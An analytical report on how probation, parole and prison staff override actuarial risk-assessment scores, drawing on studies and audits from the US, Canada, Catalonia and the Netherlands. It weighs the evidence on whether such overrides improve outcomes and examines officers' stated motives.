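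The people whose levels officers raised averaged 0.49 past convictions for violence, compared with 0.29 for those who stayed at the recommended level. They were also about a year older, with an average age of 33.0. But they had fewer past arrests for drug offences (1.26 compared with 1.89) and property offences (1.88 compared with 2.18), and fewer had been in prison for a property offence (23% compared with 35%). People with long records of theft and drug offences tend to pick up new arrests often. Officers may have raised these people's levels because they feared a serious assault, and so chose a group less likely to be rearrested for any offence.

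Part of the gap also comes from the choice of comparison group. The paper's table gives these three-year arrest rates, which differ from those in its text by about a point:

| Recommended level | Stayed there | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

Officers couldn't raise the supervision level of people who already qualified for specialised supervision, the group with the most arrests. The 7.4-point estimate is almost exactly the raw gap between everyone whose level officers raised and everyone who stayed at the recommended level, including that group. Comparing people with the same recommended level reduces the average gap to about 5.3 points. Nearly all the evidence for a benefit comes from people recommended for high supervision, because the 2.7-point gap among those recommended for standard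 supervision could easily be chance.

The comparison at the high risk level is also inexact because it mixes people who scored 6 with people who scored 8. If officers mainly raised those who scored 8, who were presumably riskier, a fair comparison would show a wider gap.

Controlling for more characteristics adjusts only for differences that the records capture. The estimate fell from 8.0 to 6.0 points when the researchers added criminal history, which shows that differences in criminal history accounted for part of the original estimate. The lowest estimate, 5.2 points, also controls for what happened during supervision, which can include drug tests, violations and employment. Closer supervision could itself change these, so controlling for them may hide part of its effect. The previous estimate of 6.6 points is therefore a better guide.

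The result at high supervision fits several explanations. In each row below, the last column is the actual arrest rate, while the other figures are invented:

| Explanation | Arrest rate if officers had not raised them | Effect of closer supervision | Arrest rate after being raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers chose riskier people, and supervision worked very well | 68% | −12 points | 56% |
| Officers chose people of average risk, and supervision worked | 63% | −7 points | 56% |
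| Officers chose safer people, and supervision did nothing | 56% | None | 56% |
| Officers chose even safer people, and supervision backfired | 53% | +3 points | 56% |

Assamidanov and Powell favour the first explanation, arguing that officers raise people who seem more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit is probably larger than their estimate. This assumes that officers judged the likelihood of arrest correctly, which is one of the things the study needed to establish. The federal evidence makes that doubtful, since federal officers moved many people to the top level who had fewer arrests than average.

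The results for downward overrides are just as ambiguous. People whom officers moved to a lower supervision level had no more arrests than others with the same recommended level. Officers may have chosen people who would have done well at any level, or supervision may make little difference to people like them. The finding is still encouraging for an agency short of staff.

A later version, in the doctoral dissertation *Essays on Crime and Law* (Assamidanov, 2024), reaches the same conclusion about upward overrides. It reports that increased supervision significantly lowers reoffending when guided by professional judgment. Other researchers may be able to check this, because the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, used data on people paroled in Georgia in the same three years for a forecasting contest.

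### Closer supervision of low-risk people

Supporters of the risk principle argue that intensive supervision can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend. Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (Federal Probation, 2016) explain this by saying that programmes may mix low-risk people with higher-risk people who influence them badly, and that frequent appointments may cause them to lose a steady job or relationships with people who keep them out of trouble. If this is right, an upward override meant to prevent a low-risk person from reoffending can make them more likely to do so.

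The federal data show no clear sign that moving low scorers up to high risk leads to more arrests. Those who were moved up were arrested about as often as those who stayed at low. But if officers moved up people who were already less likely to be arrested, this comparison could hide harm from the override.

The three researchers also studied what happened when federal officers supervised low-risk people less. Under a new policy that began in June 2012, officers were to keep contact to a minimum after drawing up the first case plan, unless circumstances changed. The median number of contacts in the first six months fell from 2.2 to 1.7 a month. The share of low-risk people with less than one contact a month rose from 7% in 2010 to 18% in 2015.

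The share of low-risk people arrested within 12 months fell from 6% before the policy to 4% afterwards. This doesn't show that the policy reduced reoffending, because the rate also fell from 30% to 26% among high-risk people, whose median number of contacts stayed the same. The earlier group also included only people whose supervision had finished by June 2012, and supervision can end early because of an arrest. Adding people whose supervision spanned the change lowers the 6% figure to 5%.

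The policy may have left victims with a smaller share of the restitution they were owed. Among low-risk people who were on supervision for less than a year, the average share paid fell from 49% before the policy to 37% after it. Courts were also ordering much larger payments by then, which could explain some of the fall.

The best evidence on moving people to a higher or lower supervision level comes from Pennsylvania, where the LSI-R score almost always determined how often people on parole met their officer. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024), a preliminary draft, compares people just below and just above two cut-offs. People who differ by only a point or two on the LSI-R differ little in other ways, so the two groups should be much alike apart from their supervision. There was no sign that staff had adjusted scores to get people over a cut-off.

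The results differed at the two cut-offs. Moving from a meeting every three months to one a month reduced reoffending by about 10%. Moving from one a month to two increased it by about 5%. LaForest-Tucker suggests that quarterly meetings are too rare to deter people, while meetings every two weeks are a burden that leads to more failures.

The first result is evidence that extra supervision doesn't always harm lower-risk people. An override that adds monthly meetings could do some good. But the lower cut-off was about 20 points out of 54, so the finding may not apply to people who score as low as 5. It also doesn't cover people convicted of sex offences or domestic violence, who were placed on maximum supervision whatever their score.

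LaForest-Tucker reports, however, that intensive probation did no better than ordinary probation in several randomised trials, and that Georgiou's 2014 study found no effect at either of two cut-offs in Washington State.

Closer supervision can also send people back to prison even if they commit no new crime. In Pennsylvania, LaForest-Tucker found that each extra parole condition, such as a curfew, increased returns to prison for technical violations by about 10%, with no clear effect on new arrests. The federal and Georgia studies counted only arrests for new offences, so their results would not include these returns to prison.

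### A study that could settle the question

A randomised trial could separate officers' judgment from the effect of supervision. Officers would request overrides as usual, but a computer would decide at random which ones took effect. It would also raise a small random sample of people whose officers hadn't asked for an override. Suppose that these were the arrest rates among people with the same original level:

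| | Kept at original level | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Officer requested an override | 12% | 8% |
| Officer did not request one | 7% | 7% |

In a hypothetical example, people whose risk level officers wanted to raise would have had a 12% arrest rate without an override, compared with 7% for everyone else, so the officers had identified real extra risk. Closer supervision cut the first group's rate by 4 points, to 8%, and would have had no effect on the others. Agencies' ordinary records would contain only the 8% rate for people whose level was raised and the 7% rate for people who kept their original level, and a researcher might conclude from these that the officers had achieved nothing.

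To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the arrest rate from 7% to 5%, the trial would need about 2,200 people in each of the two groups whose officers had requested an override. Federal officers made about 6,850 discretionary overrides of low scorers in five years, so the federal system could recruit enough people in a little over three years. Researchers would have to check that officers didn't quietly see people more often after the computer blocked an override. They should count serious violence, technical violations, returns to prison and lost jobs as well as arrests.

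Without a trial, researchers could compare people whose officers often raise risk levels with people whose officers rarely do. If an agency really does assign people to officers at random, the two groups should start out much alike, and any later difference must come from the officers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed related methods for studying bail judges. But officers who often raise levels may also be stricter in other ways, so the difference may not come from their overrides. In Pennsylvania, officers differed noticeably in how many minor violations they recorded but had little effect on new arrests.

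An agency would probably exclude some override requests from the trial. For example, few managers would let a computer block an officer's request for closer supervision of a man who had threatened a witness.

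## Why officers say they override

Federal officers must justify discretionary overrides in writing, so researchers can count their reasons. The most common reason is a drug or alcohol problem, which the PCRA already scores.

### What federal officers write

Cohen and colleagues (2020) classified the reasons for 11,502 of the 13,228 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary. Their 2016 study did the same for an earlier, smaller group but left out overrides with a policy ground, such as a sex offence. Officers could give more than one reason.

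| Reason | 2020 study | 2016 study, policy grounds left out | Scored by the PCRA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% | 35% | Yes |
| Mental health | 14.2% | – | No |
| Noncompliance | 12.4% | 17% | Yes |
| Violent history or propensity | 12.4% | – | In part |
| History of sex offending | 9.8% | – | No |
| Criminal history | 9.6% | 11% | Yes |
| New to supervision | 9.5% | – | No |
| Location monitoring | 8.9% | 13% | No |
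| Employment | – | 12% | Yes |
| Financial penalties | – | 10% | No |

The two columns differ mainly because the 2016 study left out mental health, violence and sex offending, which make up 36% of the first column. Without them, substance abuse would rise to about 39% and location monitoring to about 14%, close to the 2016 figures. Officers' reasons therefore seem to have changed little over the five years.

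More than half of the reasons in the 2020 study concerned things the PCRA measures, such as drug use, noncompliance, criminal history, work and friends. The other large group consisted of reasons that belonged under a policy override. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers filed these as discretionary because ticking a box seemed to limit their professional judgment. Some officers wrote long accounts of a person's mental health problems even though a policy category already existed. But that category may cover only severe mental illness, in which case officers worried about a milder condition had no box to tick.

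Few officers described anything like Meehl's broken-leg case. Physical health, perhaps the closest category, came up in fewer than one in ten of the discretionary overrides in the 2016 study.

Officers also give these reasons to persuade a supervisor to approve the override. An officer who fears blame if a man reoffends is unlikely to write that in her request, but she can cite his drug problem as a respectable reason for the same override.

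### Double counting

Dale, the hypothetical man on supervised release, scored 5, the highest score in the low band. Suppose he also has a drug problem worth one point. His total becomes 6, which puts him in the low/moderate band. His officer then requests an override to moderate because of his drug problem.

| Step | Level | Average contacts a month at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the drug problem: 5 | Low | 1.1 |
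| Score with the drug problem: 6 | Low/moderate | 1.7 |
| Override because of the drug problem | Moderate | 2.5 |

The drug problem has counted against Dale twice, once in the score and again in the override. Moderate starts at a score of 10, so the officer has in effect given the drug problem five points instead of one. She may not realise this if she doesn't check how the points add up before overriding.

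Her decision could still be reasonable if she knows something the point does not capture. A man who injects heroin every day may get the same point as one with a much milder problem. Officers often wrote about extensive addiction and people's failure to seek treatment, so they may have meant that the addiction was unusually severe. An officer could also cite an old addiction that earned no points. The share of reasons that mention a scored factor is therefore an upper estimate of double counting.

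In the matched federal comparison, however, people with discretionary overrides were arrested only slightly more often than others with similar scores. If officers had usually identified unusually serious problems, these people should have reoffended much more. The comparison covers overrides made for every kind of reason, so officers may have chosen well in some drug cases, but it provides little evidence that they generally knew how much extra weight to add.

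Cohen and colleagues also describe the misfiled policy reasons as double counting, which seems too broad. No PCRA item records mental illness, so an officer who cites it under the wrong heading still counts it only once.

### Overrides for extra work

Some reasons have little to do with reoffending. When a court orders location monitoring, an officer may have to check a person's movements and respond to alerts, even if that person is very unlikely to commit a crime. Collecting fines or restitution can also take a lot of time. Raising the person's supervision level makes the recorded level match the work the officer has to do.

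Officers cited location monitoring or financial penalties in 13% to 23% of the discretionary overrides in the 2016 study, depending on how often they cited both. Cohen and colleagues question whether workload should ever justify an override.

"New to supervision" is harder to interpret. The officer may not know the person yet and want to be careful. But the 2020 study used only first assessments, and most people having one are presumably new, so this reason does little to explain why an officer overrode one person's score and not another's.

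### What case files suggest about motives

Researchers can also look at which people receive overrides. In Quebec, Frechette and Lussier used a decision tree, a method that repeatedly splits a sample by whichever feature best separates people with an override from people without one. They included 130 items from the LS/CMI form and details such as age, sentence and offence.

| Group of adults in Quebec | Share with an override |
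|---|---|
| Scored 0–10 | 12.6% |
| Scored 0–10, violent or sexual offence | 29.8% |
| Scored 0–10, violent or sexual offence, intimidating or controlling | 54.1% |
| Scored 0–10, other offence | 6.3% |
| Scored 11–22 | 3.6% |
| Scored 23–43 | 1.2% |

Every override in the 54.1% group was upward. People in this group had low scores and a current conviction for violence or a sexual offence, and staff had described them as intimidating or controlling. Some may have been domestic violence cases, in which a man can have a job and no earlier convictions but still frighten his partner. The form had a place for staff to note a controlling personality, but this added nothing to the score.

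Among low scorers convicted of other offences, staff more often overrode the score if they thought the person was denying or minimising the crime. That item doesn't count towards the score either. Staff in Quebec therefore often seem to have relied on factors outside the score, whereas federal officers more often cited factors it already includes. Frechette and Lussier conclude that these overrides come from a mismatch between predicting risk and managing it.

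The type of offence mattered even without the decision tree. By their figures, staff overrode about 19% of levels for people convicted of sexual offences, 5% for violent offences, 3% for property offences and 2% for drug offences. People with jobs and high-school diplomas also had more overrides than people without them, probably because they had lower scores.

Overrides of young people's risk levels in Quebec look more like double counting, because staff tended to raise the level when the YLS/CMI had already recorded more problems. Parent and colleagues also found that staff were less likely to lower the level for young people with worse scores for family circumstances, personality or attitudes.

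The most puzzling pattern in the adult data is that staff overrode risk levels more often for older people. They overrode the levels of 2.8% of people aged 18 to 25 and 8.3% of those aged 56 or over. The rates for upward overrides alone were about 1.7% and 7.0%. Yet people generally commit fewer crimes as they get older, and the LS/CMI score does not account for current age. Frechette and Lussier (2022), in *Chaque âge a ses vertus, comme il a ses défauts*, found that the tool's prediction errors were more common among older men, especially those convicted of sexual or drug offences.

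Staff raised older people's levels, although old age would usually be a reason to lower them if staff were filling in what the score leaves out. Age itself may have had little to do with this, since older people may have had lower scores and more convictions for sexual offences. Still, the pattern suggests that staff acted more readily on facts missing from the score when those facts seemed alarming than when they were reassuring.

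### What staff say in surveys

In surveys, staff can admit things they would leave out of an official form. Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, surveyed community corrections staff across the United States. Among those required to use a tool in their decisions, about half completed it carefully and honestly and tended to follow it. The others filled it in but often made decisions that didn't match the result. Training, monitoring, belief in the tools and a sense that the agency's procedures were fair helped explain the difference.

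A more recent survey is much smaller. Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers’ Compliance With Case Management Tools*, emailed 125 Australian probation and parole staff and received 75 replies. Colorado Probation's summary of the study gives these results:

| What staff reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Frequently working on needs that the assessment had not identified | 78% |
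| Choosing a more or less restrictive option than the tool recommended | Over 50% |
| Sometimes disregarding needs that the assessment had identified | 44% |
| Completing assessments carelessly | About 33% |
| Minimising, exaggerating or manipulating assessment information | 25% |

More than half of the staff surveyed departed from recommendations, which is compatible with recorded override rates that are often below 10% because those rates are shares of cases rather than of staff. If an officer with 50 cases had a 6% chance of overriding each one, she would have about a 95% chance of making at least one override. Nearly all officers could therefore make at least one override even in an agency with a low override rate.

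Emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times more likely to misuse the tools. Staff who felt a sense of accomplishment had almost half the odds of manipulating information, but they were also more likely to decide what a person needed without consulting the assessment. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 volunteers, and the percentages have margins of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Staff who ignore assessment rules may also have been less likely to take the survey.

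English probation officers have described similar influences. In *A risky business*, Thornton presented invented cases to focus groups in six places and found that judgments of risk varied with faith in the tools, time to use them, middle managers, local practice and "fear of getting it wrong". MHS notes that some staff feel actuarial tools diminish their expert voice, which could make them want to override even scores they don't particularly object to.

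### Changing the score instead

An officer who wants a different level may be able to get it by scoring an item differently instead of using an override. Suppose Dale's officer thinks "low" is the wrong level for his score of 5. She could mark as a problem a friendship that she would normally let pass, which would raise his total to 6 and his level to low/moderate. Nobody would have to approve an override, and the record would show that she accepted the tool's result.

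Adding points to an item to raise a person's risk level is a hidden override. It is easiest when the total score is near a threshold and the item needs judgment, such as a person's attitudes or friends. A supervisor can more easily check a factual item, such as the number of past arrests. Staff could also leave points out, for example to reduce their workload.

The Australian figure of 25% suggests that altered scoring is not rare, but it doesn't show how many scores staff altered. It also includes staff who exaggerated or minimised information without a particular level in mind. Miller and Maloney also found that some American staff manipulated what they entered. In *Sensing probation in Canada*, Taylor draws on six years as a probation officer to argue that the look and feel of the LSI-R software helps explain why assessors tend to score upwards. If so, assessors inflate some scores without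 planning to raise anyone's level, though this is one former officer's account.

Override statistics don't count altered scores because they compare the recorded score with the final level. If staff openly override 6% of levels and alter the scores behind another 4%, the agency will report a rate of 6%. An agency may report a lower rate than its neighbour because its staff alter more scores.

Altered scores can also make the instrument look less accurate. Suppose 300 people genuinely score low/moderate and 18% of them reoffend. Staff then add points to move 100 low scorers into that group, and 7% of those 100 reoffend. The recorded low/moderate group now has 400 people and a reoffending rate of about 15%. A researcher would see a smaller gap between the levels and blame the tool, although the added points caused part of it.

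An agency could look for deliberately changed scores by checking whether unusual numbers of them fall just above a threshold. LaForest-Tucker found no sign of this in Pennsylvania's parole data, so the practice is evidently not widespread everywhere. Having a second person score the same file would also help, but honest assessors can disagree, so a discrepancy alone wouldn't prove that anyone had changed a score on purpose.

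Officers can also see someone more often without changing the score or the level. Cohen and colleagues warn that banning overrides could encourage officers to do this or to alter scores.

### Which explanations fit best

Officers make some overrides because the scores may not include information that can matter, such as mental illness, threats and controlling behaviour. Federal policy overrides for violence, mental illness and young people with long records offer modest evidence that such information helps. Among people who had scored moderate, 33.6% of those with one of these overrides were arrested within 24 months, compared with 29.3% of those with discretionary overrides. But most studies found that officers' overrides made prediction worse, which suggests that officers don't usually have important extra information.

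Officers also have some basis for distrusting the weights, and one who thinks a drug problem deserves more than one point may be right. The LS/CMI weights every item equally, but Frechette and Lussier cite research in which more than half of the items did not significantly separate people who reoffended from those who did not. Arbour and colleagues also found that simply adding up the items misclassifies some people.

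However, poor weights should make some scores too high and others too low. An officer who was good at spotting these mistakes would lower many risk levels, which federal officers almost never did. Distrust of the weights can't explain such a lopsided pattern unless the tool underestimates almost everyone's risk, and the federal arrest rates after overrides don't suggest that it does.

Fear of blame fits the direction of the overrides better. It also fits the people whose scores staff chose to override in Quebec, since a new offence by a low scorer convicted of violence would look preventable. McAnallen's (2022) study of probation in Northern Ireland, *From the High Hard Ground of Theory to the Swampy Lowlands*, describes this concern and cites research that warns of staff overestimating risk and responding too intrusively. *Bias and error in risk assessment and management* (2021) also notes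 how quickly the public assigns blame when something goes wrong.

Sincere concern about serious harm would produce much the same pattern as fear of blame, and an officer can have both motives. Researchers could try to distinguish them by tracking overrides after the press blames a local officer for failing to prevent a murder. If upward overrides rose sharply while the caseload stayed the same, fear of blame would be the more likely cause, although officers might also have learned something from the case.

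Habit probably matters less for discretionary overrides. These take extra writing and a supervisor's approval, so an officer acting out of habit would usually leave the score alone. Russell Webster, summarising advice by the criminologist Hazel Kemshall, describes staff who do so many assessments that they "cut and paste either mentally or literally", which could explain careless scoring or the same stock reason appearing in many files. Habit is more plausible where an office routinely overrides a whole category, such as people convicted of sex offences.

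## What official audits and prison records show

A government audit found that staff in Canada's federal prisons override about 30% of security ratings, which is roughly twice the rate in most community agencies. Auditors can examine everyone an agency admits and read files to check whether staff followed the rules, which researchers working from a sample of scores usually can't do. But auditors rarely track what people did after an override, so audits are better evidence of whom overrides affect than of whether staff were right.

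### How security classification differs from supervision

Prisons use security classification to decide whether to hold someone in minimum, medium or maximum custody. The main risks are that the person will break prison rules, attack someone or escape. A habitual shoplifter may be very likely to reoffend after release but still be safe to hold in minimum custody.

Security level also affects when people get out. In Canada, people who start their sentence at minimum security are more likely to get parole by the time they are first eligible, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022). Minimum-security prisons prepare people for a gradual return to the community. A woman serving four years can get day parole after 10 months and full parole after 16, and the prison service must normally release her after 32. If staff raise her security level in her first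 weeks, she could spend months longer in prison.

Such an override can be slow to undo. Staff are supposed to reassess a person's level after major events, such as finishing a treatment programme, and have 30 days to do so for Indigenous people. They met this deadline in only 34% of cases among Indigenous people who stayed in prison until their automatic release date.

As with community supervision, it is hard to test whether a security override was correct, because the new level can change how the person behaves.

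### Canada's Custody Rating Scale

Correctional Service Canada holds people serving sentences of two years or more. It rates each new arrival with the Custody Rating Scale, an actuarial instrument that gives extra weight to age at sentencing, age at first federal admission and number of past convictions. Staff then accept or override the result. The service developed the scale more than 30 years ago from a sample of men. By 2022, it had not validated the scale in a decade and had never validated it for Black people.

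The auditors examined admissions from April 2018 to December 2021. Almost half of the overrides were upward and the rest were downward, whereas in US federal probation 99% were upward.

Staff were most likely to raise the security levels of Indigenous women. They raised 53% of the minimum ratings the scale gave Indigenous women, compared with 27% for non-Indigenous women. They also raised 46% of minimum ratings for Indigenous men, compared with 33% for non-Indigenous people. Staff lowered 10% of medium ratings for Indigenous people and 19% for non-Indigenous people.

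These rates compare people with the same original level but don't account for other differences. For example, Indigenous women with minimum ratings may have had more serious convictions or scores closer to the medium threshold.

The table shows where people ended up after any overrides:

| Group | Admissions | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,831 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
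| Indigenous men | 3,880 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Black men | 1,134 | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| White women | 549 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Indigenous women | 462 | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| Black women | 50 | 74% | 26% | 0% |

Overrides probably don't explain why so many Black men were in maximum security, because most overrides for Black people were downward. The scale is a likelier cause, because it rates younger people as higher risk and Black people entering federal prison are younger on average.

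The scale also seems to account for most of the gap between Indigenous and other men. The men at minimum security are those whom the scale placed there and staff left alone, plus those whom staff moved down from medium. For Indigenous men, this gives:

19% = 0.54 × share rated minimum + 0.10 × share rated medium

Assuming the scale rated about 15% of men as maximum security, it would have rated about 24% of Indigenous men and 38% of other men as minimum security. After overrides, the shares were 19% and 34%, so the gap grew from about 14 percentage points to 15. Overrides still had a larger relative effect on Indigenous men, reducing their minimum-security share by about a fifth, compared with about a tenth for other men. With other plausible values for the maximum-security share, most of the gap is still present in the scale's ratings before overrides.

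### Whether Canadian staff followed the rules

Since June 2019, Canadian law has barred staff from using an Indigenous person's social history to raise the person's assessed risk, though they may use it to lower the risk or leave it unchanged. This history includes family trauma, dispossession and the loss of culture. The correctional service's policy also tells staff to consider whether options such as working with an Elder or living in a healing lodge could reduce the risk.

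The auditors read 20 files in which staff had raised an Indigenous person's level, citing security risk each time. No file showed that staff had considered whether cultural or restorative options could reduce that risk. The auditors selected these files deliberately, so the result can't be generalised to all overrides. A manager had to approve each override, but this evidently didn't ensure that staff followed the policy in these cases. The service wasn't monitoring whether they followed it either.

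The audit gives no figures on later misconduct or escapes by the people whose levels staff raised, so it doesn't show whether they were more dangerous than the scale indicated.

It also does not show how much overrides delayed parole. Indigenous people waited about two months longer than others for release on parole after they first became eligible. Higher security levels may have contributed, but so may late treatment programmes, which affected nearly everyone. Of the men serving two to four years who left prison between April and December 2021, only 6% had finished their programmes before they could first apply for day parole.

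### The Canadian service's response

Correctional Service Canada agreed with the recommendations. It promised to test the scale for Black men and retest it for women and Indigenous people, with results due in December 2023. It also promised to review every quarter why staff decisions differed from the scale. Towards the end of the audit period, it had required senior managers to oversee overrides for Indigenous people more closely.

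The service's record gave reason to doubt that much would change. In a news release, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2022) said it had raised similar issues in 2015, 2016 and 2017 and that the service had done little about them. meadowlakeNOW reported that Ivan Zinger, the federal prison ombudsman, told a parliamentary hearing that the service was "very good at producing a lot of corporate documents" but that this work didn't reach the prison floor. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts asked the service to report on changes to the scale and explain its overrides.

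Published figures on whether override rates have changed since 2021 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether these promises had affected staff's decisions by 2026.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of leave, violent reoffending and reoffending in general. Staff start most people on a 10-item screening. They use the full 43-item version if the screening shows high risk, the person has committed a violent offence or staff think it necessary. The full version rates each risk as low, medium or high. The results inform decisions about leave, transfers, treatment and parole.

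About 100 of the 750 staff who work with RisCanvi are "validators", who confirm or change the computed risk level. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch for *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that validators agreed with the computed level in at least 95% of cases. That would mean an override rate of 5% or less, but the figure is his estimate, not a published count.

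No one seems to have measured how often staff override RisCanvi. Gemma Galdon Clavell, head of the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, which examined RisCanvi, told Euronews (2024) that there was no data on how staff handled the tool's suggestions. The official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), had access to 220,672 assessments of 44,605 people. It tested the algorithm's accuracy but not the changes validators made.

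The audit found that, among people who had the full assessment and later reoffended, the tool had rated 81% as low or medium risk. Roughly 30% of the people the auditors followed reoffended, so about 24 in every 100 were reoffenders whom the tool had not rated as high risk and whose levels validators could have raised. If validators changed only 5 levels in every 100, they could have corrected at most about a fifth of these cases. They may have had no way to recognise the rest, since some people reoffend for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

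Staff may also change risk levels because of factors that the tool already includes. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's main creators, told AlgorithmWatch that staff would assess an illiterate Afghan prisoner differently from one who was an industrial engineer, whatever the tool's result. But the full version of RisCanvi already includes education, so changing the level because of it could count it twice.

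Some disagreements with a score may reflect the choice of formula. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to build alternatives to RisCanvi. Many of their models were about equally accurate and usually agreed, but sometimes gave the same person different ratings. Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest rating in those cases. This rule would settle some borderline cases without a validator having to notice them.

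### COMPAS in a New Mexico jail

The Metropolitan Detention Center in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to predict misconduct in jail. Staff complete the assessment within 72 hours of a person's arrival and can override the recommended security level for 14 approved reasons, which range from threats against staff to developmental disability. A draft report by Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, counts the overrides:

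| Year | Classifications | Overrides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17,995 | 1,061 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 20,142 | 896 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 18,299 | 948 | 5.2% |
| 2024 | 17,556 | 622 | 3.5% |
| Total | 73,992 | 3,527 | 4.8% |

This is an actual COMPAS override rate, unlike the 10% that the tool's guide suggests agencies should expect. But it comes from security decisions in a jail, so it may not apply to probation. The report also doesn't show whether the overrides were upward or downward.

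Severson left overridden cases out of the accuracy tests because staff or jail policy had replaced the tool's recommendation. The tests therefore can't show whether overrides helped. Excluding these cases could also make COMPAS look more accurate than it is, if staff tended to override the recommendations that were wrong. Comparing misconduct by original and adjusted level would help, but the jail's housing records were not detailed enough for a full analysis.

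Severson also treats the low override rate as a sign that staff used the tool objectively and reliably. It does show that they usually accepted the recommendations, but they may have done so without much thought. In this jail, the recommendations were only modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.585:

| Security level | Any misconduct | Average stay | Incidents per 1,000 people held for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
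| Minimum | 9.9% | 22 days | 235 |
| Medium | 16.6% | 39 days | 240 |
| Maximum | 26.6% | 63 days | 276 |

Much of the difference in the first column arises because people at higher levels stayed longer and had more time to break a rule. People at minimum and medium had almost the same rate of incidents per day. The levels were better at predicting who would break any rule. After Severson adjusted for length of stay, the odds of doing so were still 2.35 times as high at maximum as at minimum. An officer could reasonably have doubted more than one recommendation in 20, though she might not have known which ones to change.

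### Faulty software in Dutch probation

Dutch probation staff used OxRec, a tool with serious software errors, for about seven years, so the case is a useful test of whether staff notice when a tool is wrong. OxRec estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years from 13 facts, such as age and drug use. Staff must complete it when they advise prosecutors and courts and when they supervise people. They then give their own rating, which can differ from the tool's if they explain why. Both ratings appear in the report, so a disagreement is similar to an override but does not replace the tool's result.

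*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a January 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes the software's errors. Since 2018, the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison, so its risk estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for the others. It also gave drug problems too little weight and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, which the original tool counts as a risk factor.

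The inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty and corrected versions. For general reoffending, the faulty version gave the wrong risk category in about 21% of combinations (too low in 14% and too high in 7%). For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. The error rate among real people could be higher or lower, because some combinations are much more common than others.

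Staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their own rating matched the tool's in 78% of cases. Their 22% rate of disagreement would have been just enough to catch every wrong category, if 21% of real cases were wrong. But they might also have disagreed just as often when the tool was right. For every 100 cases, the two possibilities look like this:

| | Wrong results that staff rejected | Wrong results that staff accepted | Correct results that staff rejected |
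|---|---|---|---|
| Staff spotted every error | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Staff disagreed equally often with right and wrong results | 5 | 16 | 17 |

The second row is probably closer to the truth. If staff had spotted most of the errors, someone would probably have noticed that the tool kept underestimating prisoners' risk. Instead, the inspectorate found the errors by examining the software and alerted the probation organisations in July 2025.

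Staff also had little chance to recognise a bad result. The software didn't show them which answers had raised or lowered the estimate. It displayed OxRec's result immediately before asking for their own rating, which could pull their rating towards it. A training podcast told staff that their judgment alone was about as reliable as a coin toss. It also suggested that if they thought someone was medium risk and OxRec rated them low, they could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of medium and adjust their view.

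The five staff members the inspectorate interviewed said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and meant they had to think and explain less. Some also said they could certainly depart from it. Five interviews are too few to represent the whole workforce, and the inspectorate did not study how the errors affected the advice staff gave.

An officer who often disagreed with OxRec for good reasons might not have realised that the software was faulty, because she saw only her own cases. The pattern would have been easier to see in the combined records of all staff. If staff often rated prisoners higher than OxRec did and other people lower, the swapped formulas would have been an obvious thing to check. Agencies could use override records to find errors in their tools if they counted overrides by direction and by group.

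In February 2026, the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) announced that the probation service had paused OxRec and planned to use it again after fixing it. The ministry expected to update parliament in the autumn. In March, the responsible minister said in answers published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that the service was also investigating whether parts of the tool could be discriminatory. The inspectorate had warned that two of OxRec's factors, income and a neighbourhood score, could indirectly disadvantage people from migrant backgrounds.

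## Rules meant to limit overrides, and how well they work

Agencies try to limit overrides by listing acceptable reasons, requiring a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, setting a target override rate, or restricting how far an override can move a person's risk level and how long the change lasts. These rules give managers a record of who changed what, but there is little evidence that they prevent the overrides that make prediction worse. Very few published studies compare overrides before and after a rule took effect.

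### The federal rules

US federal probation has used several of these controls at once. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, sets its policy, according to U.S. Courts. The 2014 rules required a supervisor's approval and written reasons for discretionary overrides and called for overrides to be fairly rare, Cohen and colleagues reported in 2016.

Officers still overrode 9.4% of risk levels between August 2012 and December 2013. The larger sample that Cohen and colleagues studied in 2020 presumably includes those cases. Subtracting them leaves a rate of about 10.9% for the next three and a half years, so the rate didn't fall while the approval rule was in force.

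The studies count only overrides that supervisors approved, so requiring approval may still have lowered the rate. If supervisors turned down one request in three, the rate would have been about 15% without their review. The federal system began recording overrides electronically only in August 2012, so researchers can't compare the years studied with an earlier period.

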